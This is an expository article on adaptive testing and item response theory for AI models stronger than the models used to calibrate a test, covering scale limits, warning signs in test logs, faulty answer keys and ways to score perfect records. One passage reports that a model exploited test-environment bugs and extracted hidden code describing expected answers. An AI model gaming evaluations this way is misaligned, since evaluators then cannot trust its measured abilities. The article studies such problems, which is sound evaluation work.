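# Adaptive testing of AI models stronger than every model used to calibrate the test

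## How an adaptive test scores a model and where its scale ends

In computerized adaptive testing, software chooses each question based on the answers so far. A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one, so the test taker spends little time on questions far from their level. Licensing bodies have used adaptive tests for years, and *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (Han, 2018) lists the American nursing exam as an example. Researchers now apply the method to AI models, mainly to save money. A benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) can hold thousands of questions, and researchers learn little from the many that a strong model gets right.

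To choose questions well, an adaptive test needs an estimate of each question's difficulty beforehand, which comes from earlier models' answers. This works while new models are about as strong as the earlier ones. When a new model is stronger than all of them, the test has too few questions hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability, but the software still reports a score.

An *item* is one question or task, which a grader marks right or wrong. The *item bank* is the set of items the software can choose from. *Calibration* means estimating each item's difficulty and other properties from the answers of a set of models, called the *calibration models*.

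### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, the statistics behind adaptive testing, puts models and items on the same line. A model's position on it is its ability, written θ (theta). An item's position is its difficulty, b. The most common version, the two-parameter logistic model, turns the distance between them into a chance of success:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

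When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is exactly one half. The second parameter, a, is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises as ability grows. With a = 1, a model one unit above an item solves it 73% of the time, and a model two units above solves it 88% of the time. With a = 2, a model one unit above already solves it 88% of the time. The natural logarithm of the odds of success equals a(θ − b), so the unit of the scale is called a *logit* when discrimination is 1. Published discriminations are not always directly comparable because notation varies. Han's formula multiplies a by an extra constant of 1.702, so a discrimination of 1 in his notation is about 1.7 here.

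It is a little unclear what "chance" means for a human test taker, because nobody can answer the same question fifty times with a fresh mind. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, points out that repeatedly sampling an AI model that keeps no memory between attempts directly measures its chance of a correct answer on a single item.

Multiple-choice items need a correction, because a model that knows nothing still gets some of them right. The three-parameter version adds a floor, c:

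P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, c is about 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty now succeeds 62.5% of the time, halfway between c and 100%. Some researchers estimate c from the data. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) fixes it at one divided by the number of options, and at zero for free responses. The usual name for c, the "guessing parameter", is somewhat misleading for language models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that c can also reflect memorized answers or habits of prompting.

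Both formulas represent a model's ability as a single number, which can be misleading. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried estimating a single ability across six benchmarks and found that the estimate for one model, Amber-6.7B, rose during training while the model's score on a truthfulness benchmark fell. They settled on a separate scale for each benchmark. Ai2, the institute behind much of that work, has since built a version that estimates several abilities per model.

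### Information and standard error

Items differ in how much they reveal. If a model is nearly certain to solve an item, its success is no news. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for the two-parameter model is

I(θ) = a² · P · (1 − P)

An item's information peaks at a²/4, where ability equals difficulty. The items' information adds up to the *test information*, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of that sum.

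An ordinary item, with discrimination 1, provides 0.25 units of information when its difficulty exactly matches the model's ability. A standard error of 0.3 therefore takes 45 such items, and a standard error of 0.1 takes 400. Doubling the discrimination divides both counts by four. A guessing floor of 0.25 lowers the matched item's information from 0.25 to 0.15, so the test needs more items.

Steep items are therefore especially useful only near their own difficulty. An item with a = 3 provides 2.25 units of information at its peak, nine times as much as an item with a = 1. Two units higher on the ability scale, it provides only 0.02, while the flatter item still provides 0.10. A bank of steep items can therefore lose most of its precision abruptly for models above the difficulty of its hardest items.

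### The adaptive loop

This section uses two adaptive tests for AI models as examples. Fluid Benchmarking, by Hofmann and colleagues, tests models throughout their training, while ATLAS, by Li and colleagues, tests finished models.

The first step is calibration. Fluid Benchmarking fits the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 models on a public leaderboard. ATLAS fits the three-parameter model to the answers of 3,467 to 4,680 models, depending on the benchmark.

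Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS also treat the hardest items differently. If no calibration model solved an item, the data can't show whether it was slightly too hard for them or far too hard. Fluid Benchmarking keeps these items but effectively gives them all the same maximum difficulty, as Hofmann and colleagues explain. ATLAS drops items whose results barely vary between models, including any that every model failed.

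With a calibrated bank in hand, the loop runs like this.

1. **Start.** Nothing is known about the new model yet, so the software assumes an average one. ATLAS sets the estimate to 0 and gives the item whose difficulty lies closest to that. Fluid Benchmarking also opens with the same item for every model.

2. **Score.** After each answer the software asks which abilities would make the record so far probable. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the ability under which the observed answers are most probable, but it has no finite value while every answer is right, which is common early in a test. Both designs therefore bring in a *prior*, a distribution of ability assumed before any answers arrive. Fluid Benchmarking combines prior and answers and takes the most probable ability (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate). ATLAS takes the average over the same kind of combined distribution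 (the expected a posteriori, or EAP, estimate). Either way the prior pulls the estimate toward its own centre, an effect called shrinkage.

3. **Check whether to stop.** Fluid Benchmarking has a fixed budget, anywhere from 10 to 500 items in the experiments. ATLAS stops when the standard error falls to a target of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, though never before 30 items and never after 500.

4. **Pick the next item.** Fluid Benchmarking computes the information of every unused item at the current estimate and takes the highest. ATLAS draws at random from the top five. Han explains why operators of human exams rarely use the pure rule: it is greedy, and wears out the steepest items while others never appear.

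The test then returns to scoring. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the same loop to safety benchmarks, so the loop isn't limited to tests of knowledge or reasoning.

Adaptive testing works well inside the calibrated range. Hofmann and colleagues checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same capability. With ten items per benchmark, adaptive testing's predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for plain accuracy on ten random items. Li and colleagues found that on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items to produce ability estimates within 0.157 of those from the whole bank.

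### What fixes the scale

A model's score describes its ability relative to the models used to calibrate the test. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all while halving the discriminations also leaves every prediction unchanged. The scale's zero and unit therefore have to be set by convention, usually by giving the calibration models a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model that scores 2 is then two standard deviations above the average of those models, and a score of 2 would represent a different ability if the test were calibrated on a different set.

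*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) simulates how recalibration affects ability estimates. Choi placed 200 simulated test takers with fixed true abilities among increasingly strong populations and recalibrated the same items each time. Raising the population's mean from 0 to 3 moved the estimates of these unchanged test takers by 71% of the estimates' spread. So scores from an item bank calibrated on last year's models can't be compared with scores from the same bank after recalibration until someone links the two scales.

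The scale's zero and unit can be set by convention, but its shape above the strongest calibration model is harder to establish. Take an item with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1. The formula predicts that models at abilities 0, 1 and 2 will solve it 12%, 27% and 50% of the time, and answers from calibration models at those levels can confirm or contradict these figures. It also predicts 73% at 3 and 88% at 4, but if no calibration model was that strong, there are no answers to check those predictions against. The item's wording might be ambiguous enough that even very strong models miss it one time in ten. The true curve would then flatten out at 90%, which would be hard to detect in answers from models at 2 and below.

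Distances at the top of the scale are no more certain. Choi notes that one can stretch or squeeze an ability scale in any way that preserves the order of the models, adjust the item curves to match, and get exactly the same predicted answers. Only the choice of a logistic curve rules this out. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that the two-parameter model's formula assumes equal spacing, which the data do not establish.

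The software can still report an ability of 4 logits when the strongest calibration model is at 2. Hofmann and colleagues correctly say that the abilities of the calibration models put no ceiling on the estimate. The data show that the new model did better than the calibration models, but how much better, in logits, is extrapolated using the formula.

### Three kinds of strong result

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose the ten hardest items in a bank all have difficulty 2 and discrimination 1, with no guessing, and the strongest calibration model has ability 2. Ignore the easier items, which a strong model solves nearly every time. Each ability then implies the following for the ten items:

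| True ability | Chance on each item | Expected number solved | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 73% | 7.3 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 88% | 8.8 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 95% | 9.5 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 98% | 9.8 | 2.38 |

Between 2 and 3, the expected result changes by more than two items. Between 5 and 6, it changes by about a quarter of an item, and the standard error is larger than the difference we would want to detect. People tend to say that any model in the lower rows has "saturated" the test, a word that covers three different records, each calling for a different response.

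**The model beats every calibration model but still fails some items.** If it solves nine of the ten items, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability at which the expected number solved is nine. That is 2 + ln 9, or about 4.2, with a standard error of about 1.05. The estimate is rough and depends on the untested upper part of the curve. It is also sensitive to a single answer, dropping to 3.4 if the model solves eight items instead of nine. The one failure is still evidence against a very high ability, because a much stronger model would probably have solved that item too.

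**The model solves every item it was given, but the bank holds others.** Suppose an adaptive test ran out of budget after giving six of the ten hard items, and the model solved all six. A model with true ability 4 has a 40% chance of failing at least one of the remaining four, and a single failure would turn this record into the previous kind. The unused items may also include some that the selection rule passed over because of their low discrimination, and a strong model can fail those too. This record is called an *all-correct pattern*, but here it covers only the selected items and may not hold for the whole bank. Giving the remaining hard items takes little extra testing and should come before any statistical repair.

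**The model solves the whole bank.** In the example, this means all ten items. The strongest calibration model would do this about once in a thousand attempts, a model at 4 about 28% of the time, and a model at 5 about 61%. A perfect record is therefore good evidence that the new model is stronger than the calibration models. It sets no upper limit on the model's ability, because a model at 8 and a model at 5 that both solve every item have the same record. Only new items can distinguish them.

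Using a different scale does not solve this problem. Choi tried one that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means mastery of every task in the domain, and raised the ability of a simulated population until a quarter of the test takers had perfect scores. Among the top fifth, the number of distinct ability estimates fell from 369 to about 43 on the ordinary scale, and to the same number on the bounded scale.

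## Recognising that a model has outrun the item bank

A final score of 3.4 looks the same whether the bank held fifty items with difficulty near 3.4 or none above 2. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart only by reading the test log, which records the items the software chose, their order, how the standard error fell, and why the test stopped.

### The loop at the top of the bank

Suppose a model has ability 5, the bank's hardest items have difficulty 2, and every item has discrimination 1 and no guessing. The test looks normal at first, but the ability estimate soon passes 2 and the software has no harder items to give.

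From then on, the most informative unused item is the hardest one left. The software uses up the items at 2, then those at 1.5, then those at 1. The items get easier even though the model keeps answering correctly, which is the easiest sign to spot in a log, since an adaptive test normally gives a harder item after a right answer.

Suppose the bank has ten items at difficulty 2 and ten more at every half-logit step below. For our model at ability 5, the ten hardest items give a standard error of 1.49, and the next forty bring it down to 0.96. Even if the bank had infinitely many easier steps, the standard error would never fall below about 0.92, because each step provides about 60% of the information of the step above it. A test set to stop at a standard error of 0.3 will therefore run until it reaches its item limit or has used every item in the bank.

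A larger supply of items at 2 would make the target reachable, but the price rises steeply with ability:

| Model's ability | Items of difficulty 2 needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 57 |
| 4 | 106 |
| 5 | 246 |
| 6 | 630 |

The last figure is already beyond the 500-item limit in ATLAS.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a mild case of this in *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*. They tested 38 language models on a Chinese bank of 2,815 medical questions, using difficulties estimated from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. The hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, and the adaptive test put the ability of the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, at 2.42. The test stopped when the standard error reached 0.316, which took about 23 questions for models with abilities a little above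 0 and 73 for o1. The bank had enough questions to reach that threshold even for o1, so the test ended normally and nothing in the final score looked odd.

The success rate is more revealing. An adaptive test should give a strong model harder questions than the bank's average and so push its success rate down toward one half. But o1 solved 90.4% of its adaptive questions, compared with 90.7% of the whole bank, because the software could not find questions noticeably harder for it.

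Another sign is that the test stops at its item limit before reaching its target precision, which also happens in tests of people. *A Computerized Adaptive Test for the Knowledge of Effective Parenting Test–Internalizing Module* reports 1,000 cases with a target standard error of 0.50 and a limit of 18 items. The test stopped at the limit in 123 cases, and 95 of those had ability estimates above 1.

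Some designers add a rule that ends the test once further items barely reduce the standard error. Luijten, Schalet and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing patient burden of PROMs in healthcare through advanced computerized adaptive testing*, tried this on anxiety and depression questionnaires, where healthy children fall outside the range the questions cover. For children who reported no symptoms, the rule cut the anxiety test from 12 questions to 7, but it also moved their scores by more than 0.3 standard deviations. For a sick child, the shorter test may be worth that change in score. In a test of a new AI model, a standard error that has stopped falling is better treated as a warning that the model may be beyond the item bank's range than as a reason to stop and publish the score.

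### When the software reports too much precision

The warning signs above assume that the reported standard error is honest, and it can be too small for two reasons.

Some designs count the prior as if it were data. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, give the usual formula for a MAP estimate:

SE = 1 / √(1/σ₀² + Σ a² · P · (1 − P))

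Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the prior, which they set to 1. The reported standard error can therefore never exceed 1, even if every item is too easy to provide any information. Their adaptive test, like Fluid Benchmarking, has a fixed number of items, so test length can't be used to detect the problem either.

The software also computes an item's information at the estimated ability, because the true ability is unknown. If the estimate is 3 and the true ability is 5, it calculates 0.20 units of information for an item of difficulty 2, when the item really provides 0.05.

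Item selection also changes at the top of the scale. Steep (high-discrimination) items lose information quickly above their own difficulty, and for a model three logits above an item, the most informative discrimination is only about 0.8. A selection rule that favored steep items in the middle of the scale therefore starts to favor flat ones, but low discrimination is also a common symptom of a faulty item. Li and colleagues note that selecting by information normally keeps low-quality items out of the test, but this protection weakens where a single bad item does the most damage.

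### How much of the bank still carries information

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) counted the items that stop being useful at each end of the scale. The study fitted a neural-network version of item response theory to the answers of 12 models to 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. It treats an item's information as near zero if it is below 0.0001. Reaching a standard error of 1 would take ten thousand items with information of 0.0001 each.

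| Position among the 12 models | Ability | Near-zero items, difficulty taken as exact | Near-zero items, averaged over uncertain difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | −7.43 | 70.2% | 9.3% |
| 25th percentile | −1.64 | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 1.55 | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| 75th percentile | 3.47 | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| Strongest | 6.78 | 88.0% | 6.5% |

By the usual calculation, 88% of the item bank is already useless for testing the strongest calibration model, and presumably even more of it would be useless for a stronger new model.

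The last column needs careful reading because answers from 12 models leave an item's difficulty quite uncertain. Mandujano Reyes averaged information over the range of difficulties that the answers allow, instead of computing it at the single best estimate. Some of those difficulties are closer to the strong model's ability, so the average is rarely near zero. The average shows only that an item *might* be informative. This helps in deciding what to try next, but it isn't evidence that the bank has items hard enough for the model.

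The practical gain was also modest. Choosing items by averaged information recovered the full ranking better than the usual method in 8 of 10 comparisons, but neither method reliably beat random selection. Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the use of a ranking produced by the same fitted model, which almost any decent sample of items can recover. The averaging also holds discrimination fixed, because letting it vary along with difficulty gave badly calibrated probabilities. This omission matters for the strongest models, because discrimination determines how quickly an item's information falls as ability rises above its difficulty. Even with these simplifications, the study could confidently separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of models.

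### Does item response theory avoid ceiling effects?

A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch near 100%. Li and colleagues present ATLAS as a way to overcome it, and show that models whose accuracies bunch at the top have abilities spread from about 1.5 to 2.5.

The safety study has a more extreme example in Anthropic Red Team, a benchmark of 1,000 items taken from people's attempts to provoke harmful answers, where a safe response counts as correct. Of 77 models, 67 scored above 0.95. Spagliardi and colleagues nevertheless placed those 67 at abilities from 1.19 to 6.06, and point out that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can be almost five units apart in ability.

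A good part of this spread comes from the change of units. A score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses in 1,000, and 0.999 means one. The log-odds are 3.1 and 6.9, so the two models are 3.8 apart before anyone fits an item model. A logit scale stretches differences near 100%, including those due to noise. If the better model had given two unsafe responses instead of one, its log-odds would have dropped by 0.7.

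The rest comes from the items and is a real gain. Under the two-parameter model, when all models answer the same items, the maximum-likelihood estimate depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the items solved. Suppose a test has ten items of difficulty 2, five with discrimination 1 and five with discrimination 2. Two models that each solve nine items have the same accuracy, but the one that failed an item with discrimination 1 gets an estimate of 3.8, while the one that failed an item with discrimination 2 gets 3.2.

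Li and colleagues tested whether the difference is signal or noise by splitting each benchmark into random halves and comparing the rankings from each half. On WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, the rankings by ability agreed better (a correlation of 0.981) than the rankings by accuracy (0.943). This is decent evidence for the method overall, but the correlation covers weak and strong models together and could be high even if the order of the top ten were random.

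The gain disappears when models have perfect records. Two models that solve all ten items have the same sum of discriminations, so they get the same estimate whatever their true abilities. The method separates near-perfect models by weighing the items they fail, and a perfect model fails none. An adaptive test may still give two perfect models different scores if they saw different questions, as can happen under ATLAS's partly random selection, but that difference comes from which questions were drawn.

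The claim is partly right. Item response theory makes better use of the last few failures than accuracy does, but its results then depend on whether those failures are genuine.

### False ceilings

Some answers are marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. If five of a hundred items of difficulty 2 have wrong keys, a model that answers every question correctly gets 95 marks, and the software estimates its ability at 4.9 with a standard error of 0.46. A much stronger model would get the same estimate, but the small standard error, which the five bad keys produce, makes the measurement look successful. With correct keys, the model would have had a perfect score, and the evaluator would have known that the bank was too easy.

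Errors on this scale are common. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks (2025)* uses patterns in models' answers to pick out suspicious questions for experts to review. In a summary of that work, Stanford AI Lab puts the error rate in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, as high as 5%. Correcting the errors moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second from the top among the models compared.

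Coding tasks have a similar problem, though they use automatic tests instead of an answer key. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 programming tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The auditors estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In one, the instructions showed a line beginning with one space but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

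Some of the broken tasks lowered scores because their tests were too strict and rejected correct work, while others raised scores because their tests checked too little and accepted unfinished work. If only 70% of the tasks are sound and a model passes 80%, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so adding the broken 30% back to its score would not correct it.

Occasional slips also produce a false ceiling. A model that knows the answer may write it in a format the grader rejects, or run out of time. Some versions of item response theory allow for this by capping an item's success curve below 100%, but someone still has to estimate the cap. Rerunning the failed items helps distinguish slips from wrong answer keys, because a slip usually disappears on some attempts while an error in the key affects every attempt.

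All this makes a cluster of scores just below 100% hard to interpret. On September 1, 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, which tracks a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark. The roughly 5% of questions that these models got wrong could be very hard or flawed, and we can't tell which from the average scores.

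Statistics can shorten the search for bad items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks to rank items by how likely they were to be mislabeled. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabeled. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) warns that many such indicators rely on assumptions that AI benchmarks may not meet, such as those about the distribution of ability or the shape of the item curves. The flags are useful for deciding which items to read first. I would not let software delete hard items because of a flag alone, since a sound item that only the strongest models solve can look odd in data from weaker ones.

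### False perfection

Successes can also be misleading. If a test question leaks into a model's training data, the model may solve it from memory. When the calibration models have already seen the item, calibration tends to make it look easy, so a later success raises the ability estimate only slightly. *BenchMarker (2026)* reports that contaminated items generally appear easier and less discriminating, although in AQUA, a set of algebra questions, they appeared slightly harder. A leak after calibration does more harm, because the item keeps its high difficulty rating and a memorized answer inflates the ability estimate.

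Wrong answer keys are useful here because a capable model has little reason to agree with them. Land found that one leading reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, against 38% for comparable models. Land considers this consistent with contamination or tuning the model too closely to the benchmark. By the same logic, a perfect score on a bank known to contain wrong keys should make an evaluator suspicious.

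Models can also cheat during the test. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and used forbidden strategies more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR measures ability by the length of the software tasks a model can complete, and its estimate for this model was more than twenty times as high when it counted cheating attempts as successes instead of failures.

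There is no obviously right way to score an attempt in which the model cheated. Marking it as a failure can put a false ceiling on the model's measured ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Marking it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting estimates robust.

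### A checklist for a suspiciously strong result

The first two checks need only the item bank and the log. The third takes people's time and may change the record, so the fourth should come after it.

1. Measure the headroom. Subtract the model's estimated ability from the difficulty of the hardest usable items, leaving out any that are broken or leaked. In the medical test, this gives 1.44 − 2.42, or about −1 logit. A negative number means that the model is above the bank. A positive one is reassuring only if several items lie up there, since a single hard item may have a wrong key. Check the log for the other signs too: items that get easier after correct answers, a success rate far above one half, and a test that ended at its item limit.

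2. Compute the information at the estimate, from the items alone and without the prior. Then add the information of all the unused items, which gives the best standard error the bank could deliver. Repeat the calculation one logit higher, in case the estimate is too low. A hundred items of difficulty 2 give a standard error of 0.31 at an ability of 4, but 0.47 at 5 and 0.75 at 6. If the best possible figure misses the target, a longer test from the same bank won't fix it.

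3. Read the failures by hand. Near the ceiling there are few of them, and each can move the score by half a logit or more. Sort them into genuine errors, bad items and slips, and rerun the ones that might be slips. OpenAI had five engineers review each flagged task and form their own judgment before they looked at the automated analysis, a sensible precaution against simply agreeing with the software. Read a sample of the successes on the hardest items as well, because leaks and cheating won't show up among the failures.

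4. Estimate the ability again with a different prior, and then without the top items. If the record is just ten solved items of difficulty 2, doubling the standard deviation of a prior centered on 0 moves the most probable ability from 2.9 to 4.2, so the prior is supplying much of the score. Next, remove the few hardest items and see how far the estimate moves. A large drop means that the score rests on those items, and someone should check their keys, their secrecy and the model's work on them before anybody relies on the number.

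## Scoring a model that answers every item correctly

Even when an evaluator has checked a perfect record and found nothing wrong, maximum likelihood, the standard scoring method, gives an infinite ability estimate. Psychometricians have devised several finite substitutes, but most assume that the test taker's ability is only just beyond the hardest items, an assumption that may be badly wrong for a new AI model.

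### Why the estimate is infinite

Under the two-parameter model, the probability of solving all n items is the product of the chances on each one:

L(θ) = P₁(θ) × P₂(θ) × … × Pₙ(θ)

As long as discriminations are positive, every factor rises with ability and approaches 1 without reaching it, and so does the product. Since a higher ability always makes the perfect record more probable, no finite ability maximizes that probability.

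The slope of the log-likelihood also shows that a perfect score has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Briggs, in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, gives the slope as the sum of aᵢ(uᵢ − Pᵢ), where uᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The estimate lies where this slope is zero. If every uᵢ is 1, every term is positive at every finite ability, so the slope never reaches zero. Adding a guessing floor doesn't change this, because the three-parameter curve also keeps rising toward 1.

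In the running example, with ten items of difficulty 2 and discrimination 1, the probability of a perfect record is 0.28 at ability 4, 0.83 at 6 and 0.98 at 8. The probability keeps rising as ability increases, though more slowly at high abilities.

Adding items doesn't make the estimate finite if the model solves them all, because each correct answer multiplies the likelihood by another factor that rises with ability. Going from ten items to forty lowers the probability of a perfect record from 0.28 to 0.006 at ability 4, but only from 0.98 to 0.91 at ability 8. The longer record rules out more low abilities but still sets no upper limit. A harder item makes the estimate finite only if the model fails it. For example, if the evaluator adds an item of difficulty 6 to the original ten and the model fails it, the estimate drops to about 5.3.

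### A few failures may not be enough

*The four-parameter logistic item response theory model as a robust method* studies adaptive tests in which the success curve has a cap below 100% to allow for slips. With a cap d, the two-parameter formula becomes

P(correct) = d / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a model solves 49 of fifty items, each with difficulty 2 and d = 0.98, the likelihood is P⁴⁹(1 − P), which is greatest when P = 49/50 = 0.98. The curve reaches 0.98 only at infinite ability, so the estimate is infinite despite the failure. Under the formula, even an infinitely able model is expected to miss one item in fifty, exactly as many as this model missed.

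With 48 right out of 50, the estimate is finite again, at 5.87, compared with 5.18 without the cap. The estimate is sensitive to the choice of cap. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* uses 0.95 in a worked example, and at that value 48 out of 50 would also give an infinite estimate. If the items differ in difficulty, the estimate also depends on which item the model failed, and failing one of the harder items can keep it finite.

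Capping the curve is still reasonable when slips are common, but evaluators should then expect infinite estimates for some near-perfect models as well as for perfect ones.

### Warm's weighted likelihood

*Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory* (Warm, 1989) introduced the best-known finite substitute for a different purpose, to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood. On short tests, maximum likelihood tends to place people too far from the difficulty of the items. Warm's method multiplies the likelihood by a weight before finding the maximum. Under the two-parameter model, the weight is the square root of the test information.

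Information fades at abilities far above the items, so the weight fades too, and this eventually pulls the rising likelihood back down. For ten identical items, the perfect record has likelihood P¹⁰ and the weight is proportional to √(P(1 − P)). Their product is

P^10.5 × (1 − P)^0.5

which is greatest at P = 10.5/11. The method has in effect added half a success and half a failure. The estimate for the running example is therefore 2 + ln(10.5/0.5) = 2 + ln(21), or about 5.04. Bechger and Partchev (2020), in *Hot on the Trail of Warm*, derive the general rule for identical items, from which a perfect record on n of them lies ln(2n + 1) logits above their difficulty.

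*On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* (Magis and Verhelst, 2016) proves that Warm's estimate is finite for every pattern of answers, including under models that cap the probability of a correct answer. In the example with the 0.98 cap, 49 correct answers out of 50 give an estimate of about 5.9.

The half failure comes from Warm's weight, which for the two-parameter model is mathematically the Jeffreys prior. Bechger and Partchev recount that Warm noticed the connection but resisted interpreting the weight as a prior. A Bayesian would use different priors for two populations known to differ in ability, whereas Warm's weight depends only on the test. Bechger and Partchev see no objection to basing the estimate on the test alone.

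The weight contains no information about how strong a new AI model might be. It favors abilities near the difficulty of the items, and in an adaptive test it also depends on which items the software selected.

When the test has forty items instead of ten, Warm's estimate for a perfect record rises to 2 + ln(81), or about 6.39, and with a hundred items it reaches 7.30. Some of this rise is justified, because a longer perfect record is stronger evidence against low abilities. But a model whose true ability is 8 will probably get a perfect record at all three lengths, so its score will mostly reflect how long the test was.

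The standard error barely falls as items are added. It is 1.52 for ten items and 1.44 for forty, and it cannot fall below 1.41 while the model answers every item correctly. If a score keeps climbing while its standard error stays near 1.4, this effect is probably the reason.

### Subtracting part of a point

Software for the Rasch model, the version of item response theory in which every item has the same discrimination, often uses a cruder correction. Linacre explains in *Extreme scores* that the program Winsteps leaves out perfect and zero scores while it estimates everything else, then puts them back and gives them finite values.

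It does this by subtracting a fraction of a point, usually 0.3, from the perfect score (Winsteps, *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures = 0.3*). A score of 10 out of 10 becomes 9.7, and the ability in the running example is 2 + ln(9.7/0.3), or about 5.48.

The manual says that no value, including 0.3, is the correct one, and suggests a range from 0.1 to 0.5. It credits the statistician Joseph Berkson with recommending 0.5, the most cautious choice, and cites work by John Tukey in support of 0.167. In our example, 0.5 gives 4.94, 0.167 gives 6.08 and 0.1 gives 6.60. A related manual page, Winsteps' *Xtreme (extreme score adjustment)*, shows a setting of 0.01 for users who want more extreme results, which would put the model at 8.91.

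Warm's method is a correction of the same kind. Winsteps' *WMLE = Warm's Weighted Maximum Likelihood Estimation (WLE) = No* describes it as an adjustment to the raw score, and for ten identical items the adjustment removes about 0.45 of a point. Warm's method sets this fraction by a formula instead of leaving it to the user, as the other correction does.

Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, collects eight ways to estimate ability from a perfect score. Wright's premise is that nobody would have given the person the test unless it seemed relevant, so a perfect score implies an ability only slightly above the test's range.

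One of Wright's methods takes the ability at which a perfect record has an even chance of occurring. Another adds the squared standard error of the next score down, and a third adds 1.65 times that standard error, which makes the difference just statistically significant. The evaluator can also add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. The running example gives these values, with forty items of the same difficulty for comparison:

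| Rule for a perfect record | 10 items | 40 items |
|---|---|---|
| One right and one wrong answer added | 4.40 | 5.71 |
| Even chance of a perfect record | 4.63 | 6.05 |
| Half a point subtracted | 4.94 | 6.37 |
| Warm's estimate | 5.04 | 6.39 |
| Next score down plus its squared standard error | 5.31 | 6.69 |
| 0.3 of a point subtracted | 5.48 | 6.89 |
| Next score down plus 1.65 standard errors | 5.94 | 7.33 |
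| 0.1 of a point subtracted | 6.60 | 7.99 |

Wright considers most of the differences between such methods hair-splitting, which is fair for a school test on which a few pupils get full marks. That view is harder to accept when the perfect scorer is the model of most interest and the choice of method moves its score by two logits.

Wright's rule of thumb is that a perfect score should lie at least one logit above the next score down, and that a gap of more than 1.2 logits needs convincing justification. In the example, nine right out of ten gives 4.20, so the rule puts a perfect score at about 5.2 to 5.4. Subtracting half a point from the perfect score gives an estimate below that range, and subtracting 0.3 gives one slightly above it. The rule mainly keeps the spacing between adjacent scores regular, and we can't use it to determine whether the model is at 5 or at 8.

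### Fences, constants and switches

In 2016, Kyung Han proposed adding two imaginary items, a very easy one that the software always counts as solved and a very hard one that it always counts as failed. *Analyzing the Maximum Likelihood Score Estimation Method with Fences in ca-MST* (Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk, 2019) describes typical settings for these "fences", with difficulties of −3.5 and 3.5 and a discrimination of 3 for both.

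The upper fence supplies the failure that the real record lacks. In the running example the lower fence has practically no effect, so the estimate lies where

10 × (1 − P) = 3 × P(fence)

and that happens at about 3.59. The fence is therefore a strong assumption. Moving it from 3.5 to 6 raises the estimate to 5.32, and moving it to 8 raises it to 6.8, with no new answers from the model.

The estimate can still pass the fence. With forty solved items it reaches 4.56, a full logit beyond the fence, because enough real successes can outweigh one imaginary failure. R Documentation's *mlef {TestDesign}* describes an implementation with a firmer limit, an optional cut-off that keeps scores between −4 and 4 by default.

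Fences also change the scores of models that missed at least one item. With the fence, the score for nine right out of ten drops from 4.20 to 3.32. An evaluator who adds fences only for models with perfect scores would therefore rank a model with ten right (3.59) below one with nine right (4.20).

Switching between scoring methods can also give a model a higher score for getting an item wrong. Han reports that operational tests often use Bayesian scoring for the first few items and maximum likelihood for the final score. This works if the test taker eventually makes a mistake, but a model too strong for the item bank may never make one, and the final step then fails. If the software falls back on a Bayesian score with the prior from the previous section's checklist, centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a model that answers all ten items correctly scores 2.9, while one that misses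 a single item scores 4.2 by maximum likelihood.

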